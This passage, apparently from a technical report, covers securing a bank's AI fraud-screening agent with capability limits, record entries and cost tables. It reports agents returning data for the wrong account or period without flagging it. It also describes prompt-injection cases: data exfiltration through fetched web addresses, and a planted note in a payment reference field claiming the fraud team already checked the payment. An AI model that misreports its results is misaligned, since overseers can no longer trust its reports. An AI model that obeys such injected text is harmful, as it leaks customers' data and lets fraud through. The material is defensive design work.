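For an investigating agent, then, it makes more sense to leave reading flexible and restrict actions, as CapLite does. Its model can make up to ten lookups, using the result of each to choose the next. But ordinary software allows an action only if the user's request specifies whom or what it affects, such as the recipient and the amount. None of the 13,935 main attacks that Xu and colleagues tried succeeded. However, the agent also completed far fewer tasks, and in 43% of the failures the model had left a necessary action out of its plan. A screening agent at a bank should have this problem less often, because it needs only three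 actions (approve, block or text the cardholder), which the builder can list in advance.

Looser restrictions interfere less with ordinary work, but they also provide less protection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can retrieve documents and write notes but has no access to messaging, credentials or software deployment. In *LivePI* (2026), a defense that restricted high-risk tools had little effect on 123 ordinary tasks, although its rules didn't cover many of the tools those tasks used.

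Wider read access still exposes more data and gives attackers more places to hide instructions. A read-only tool can also leak data, because an agent can send out private data in a web address it fetches. Instructions to fetch an attacker's address succeeded against an unprotected agent in 85 of 168 attempts. CapLite blocked all of these attacks by checking the destination of every read. The bank can similarly limit the history tool to the bank's own database and the account behind the current payment.

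Hostile text can also fool the reader into answering "no" when the truth is "yes", even though it can't make the reader pass on an instruction. A note in a payment's reference field, for example, might persuade it that the fraud team has already checked the payment. The bank should therefore take its facts from records that a thief can't write in, such as the login system's log, whenever possible. It should also avoid free-text summaries. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), 63.7% of hidden instructions still reached the reader's summaries, and the acting agent was safe only as long as it didn't follow them.

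### Rules that apply to every gate

Whatever the reason for the gate, the record should distinguish a history that nobody opened from one that somebody opened and found clean. The bank needs at least four entries:

| Entry | What happened | What the bank may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | Nobody opened the history | Nothing about its contents |
| Lookup failed | The search returned an error | Nothing about its contents |
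| Examined, nothing found | The search ran and found no signs of fraud | No signs in the accounts and dates searched |
| Examined, signs found | The search found signs of fraud | The payment needs a decision |

The entry should also give the accounts and dates that the search covered. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a different machine or period when they couldn't find the requested data, and the managing agent sometimes carried on without noticing. Without those details, a clean result for the wrong account at the bank would look the same as one for the right account.

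These entries take up almost no storage, but they leave the bank with far fewer labels for training its models, because it can no longer count every unexamined payment as honest. They also help only if every later form has a field for them. In the contract example from Ma and colleagues, the summary form had no field for the reviewer's identity.

Verdicts should stay open to revision, and the rule should name the events that reopen them, which must be able to happen while the history is closed. For the bank, these could include a dispute from the cardholder, a confirmed fraud involving the same phone, or a match with a pattern that the random draw has just revealed. Reopening a payment after the money has gone may not recover the money, but it can stop the next payment. This adds work, since one confirmed fraud on a shared office device might reopen hundreds of honest payments. The bank can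 limit that work by starting with the check that takes the least effort.

Closing a case should also take at least as much evidence as escalating it, as it does in AIDA. Applied literally, this rule would make the bank investigate every payment before approving it, which is too expensive when almost all payments are honest. The bank can avoid this by separating the decision to approve a payment from the finding that it is honest. It can approve a payment on little evidence, because holding it would cost more than the risk justifies, but it shouldn't record the payment as honest until somebody has examined it.

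If another model challenges a verdict, it should start in a fresh context with the evidence and the proposed verdict, but without the reasoning behind it. AIDA and the harness for MedEVM both separate the reviewer this way. This adds at least one more model call per case, and a reviewer built on the same model will share some of its blind spots. The reviewer must also be able to order the missing lookup, or it can only reinterpret the same incomplete file.

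Some builders prefer to let the agent ask for more access whenever it is unsure. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control...* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a language model that decides what access each new task needs, scores the risk of that access and estimates its own uncertainty. The software grants the request automatically if both risk and uncertainty are low, and otherwise asks a person. Similarly, the small router in *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) handles a request itself when its confidence is high, and otherwise passes it to a stronger model.

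Both designs make the model's judgment part of the rule again. The agent was sure that the $140 purchase was routine, so a rule that responds to doubt would have done nothing. Fleming and colleagues say the uncertainty estimates still need calibration and that an attacker might manipulate them through prompt injection. Their rule would also delay an uncertain agent's read-only requests, because high uncertainty sends even low-risk requests to a person. An agent's doubt is a good reason to give it access to a lookup, as long as it can also get that access in ways that don't depend on its doubt.

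### The payments agent, line by line

The bank can now rewrite its rules so that the quick check tests whether the phone is new to the account and has been used to pay from at least three other accounts in the past week.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | None | Software runs it on every payment |
| First label | The agent reads the transaction record | The same, but a separate reader handles free text |
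| The history opens if | The label is "suspicious" | The label is "suspicious", the check answers yes, or the 5% draw picks the payment |
| The agent can | Look up any history the label allows | Look up only this account, then approve, block or text the cardholder |
| Record of an unopened history | "No indicators of fraud found" | "Approved, history not examined" |
| What reopens an approval | Nothing the agent can reach | A dispute, a confirmed fraud on the same phone, or a newly found pattern |
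| Clearing after reading the history | The agent decides alone | A reviewer in a fresh context can order another lookup |

The thief's phone was new to the account and had made payments from six other accounts, so the check returns yes. The agent can therefore open the history even though it has labeled the payment "routine", and it can see that somebody reset the password the night before.

To estimate the overall effect, suppose the check flags 60% of frauds and 1% of honest payments, whatever the agent's label. As before, the history reveals 95% of frauds. It also makes 2% of honest payments look fraudulent, probably including many that the check flags, such as payments from a phone shared by a large family. Suppose the history does this for half of the honest payments the check flags. Totals may differ slightly from the sums of the rows because of rounding.

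| Payments | Number | Histories opened | Frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" | 650 | 650 | 152 | 10 |
| "Routine", check answers yes | 117 | 117 | 23 | 47 |
| "Routine", picked at random | 462 | 462 | 1 | 7 |
| "Routine", not examined | 8,771 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total after** | 10,000 | 1,229 | 176 | 63 |
| **Total before** | 10,000 | 650 | 152 | 10 |

The new rules cut missed frauds from 48 to about 24 but nearly double the number of histories opened. Suppose a history costs $5 to read, a cheap check 10 cents, a missed fraud $500 and a false alarm $20. The old design then costs about $27,400 in lookups, losses and false alarms, and the new one about $20,600. Opening every history would cost about $58,900. If reading a history cost 10 cents, the bank should remove the gate. These figures exclude the cost of the reviewer and any frauds it catches.

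Nearly all the improvement comes from the cheap check, which recovers its cost if it exposes more than about five of the 40 frauds that the agent clears. The random draw costs about $2,100 more than it recovers directly, but it samples the 16 frauds that both the label and the check miss. It will catch only about three of them in 40,000 payments, so the bank will need several months of results if it handles 10,000 payments a month.

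The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. At the 0.129% rate in Sharma's data, the cheap check would cost about $1,700 more than it saved. To come out ahead, the bank would need a check that cost one cent and flagged only one honest payment in 1,000. If it still caught 60% of frauds, it would save about $490 per 10,000 payments.
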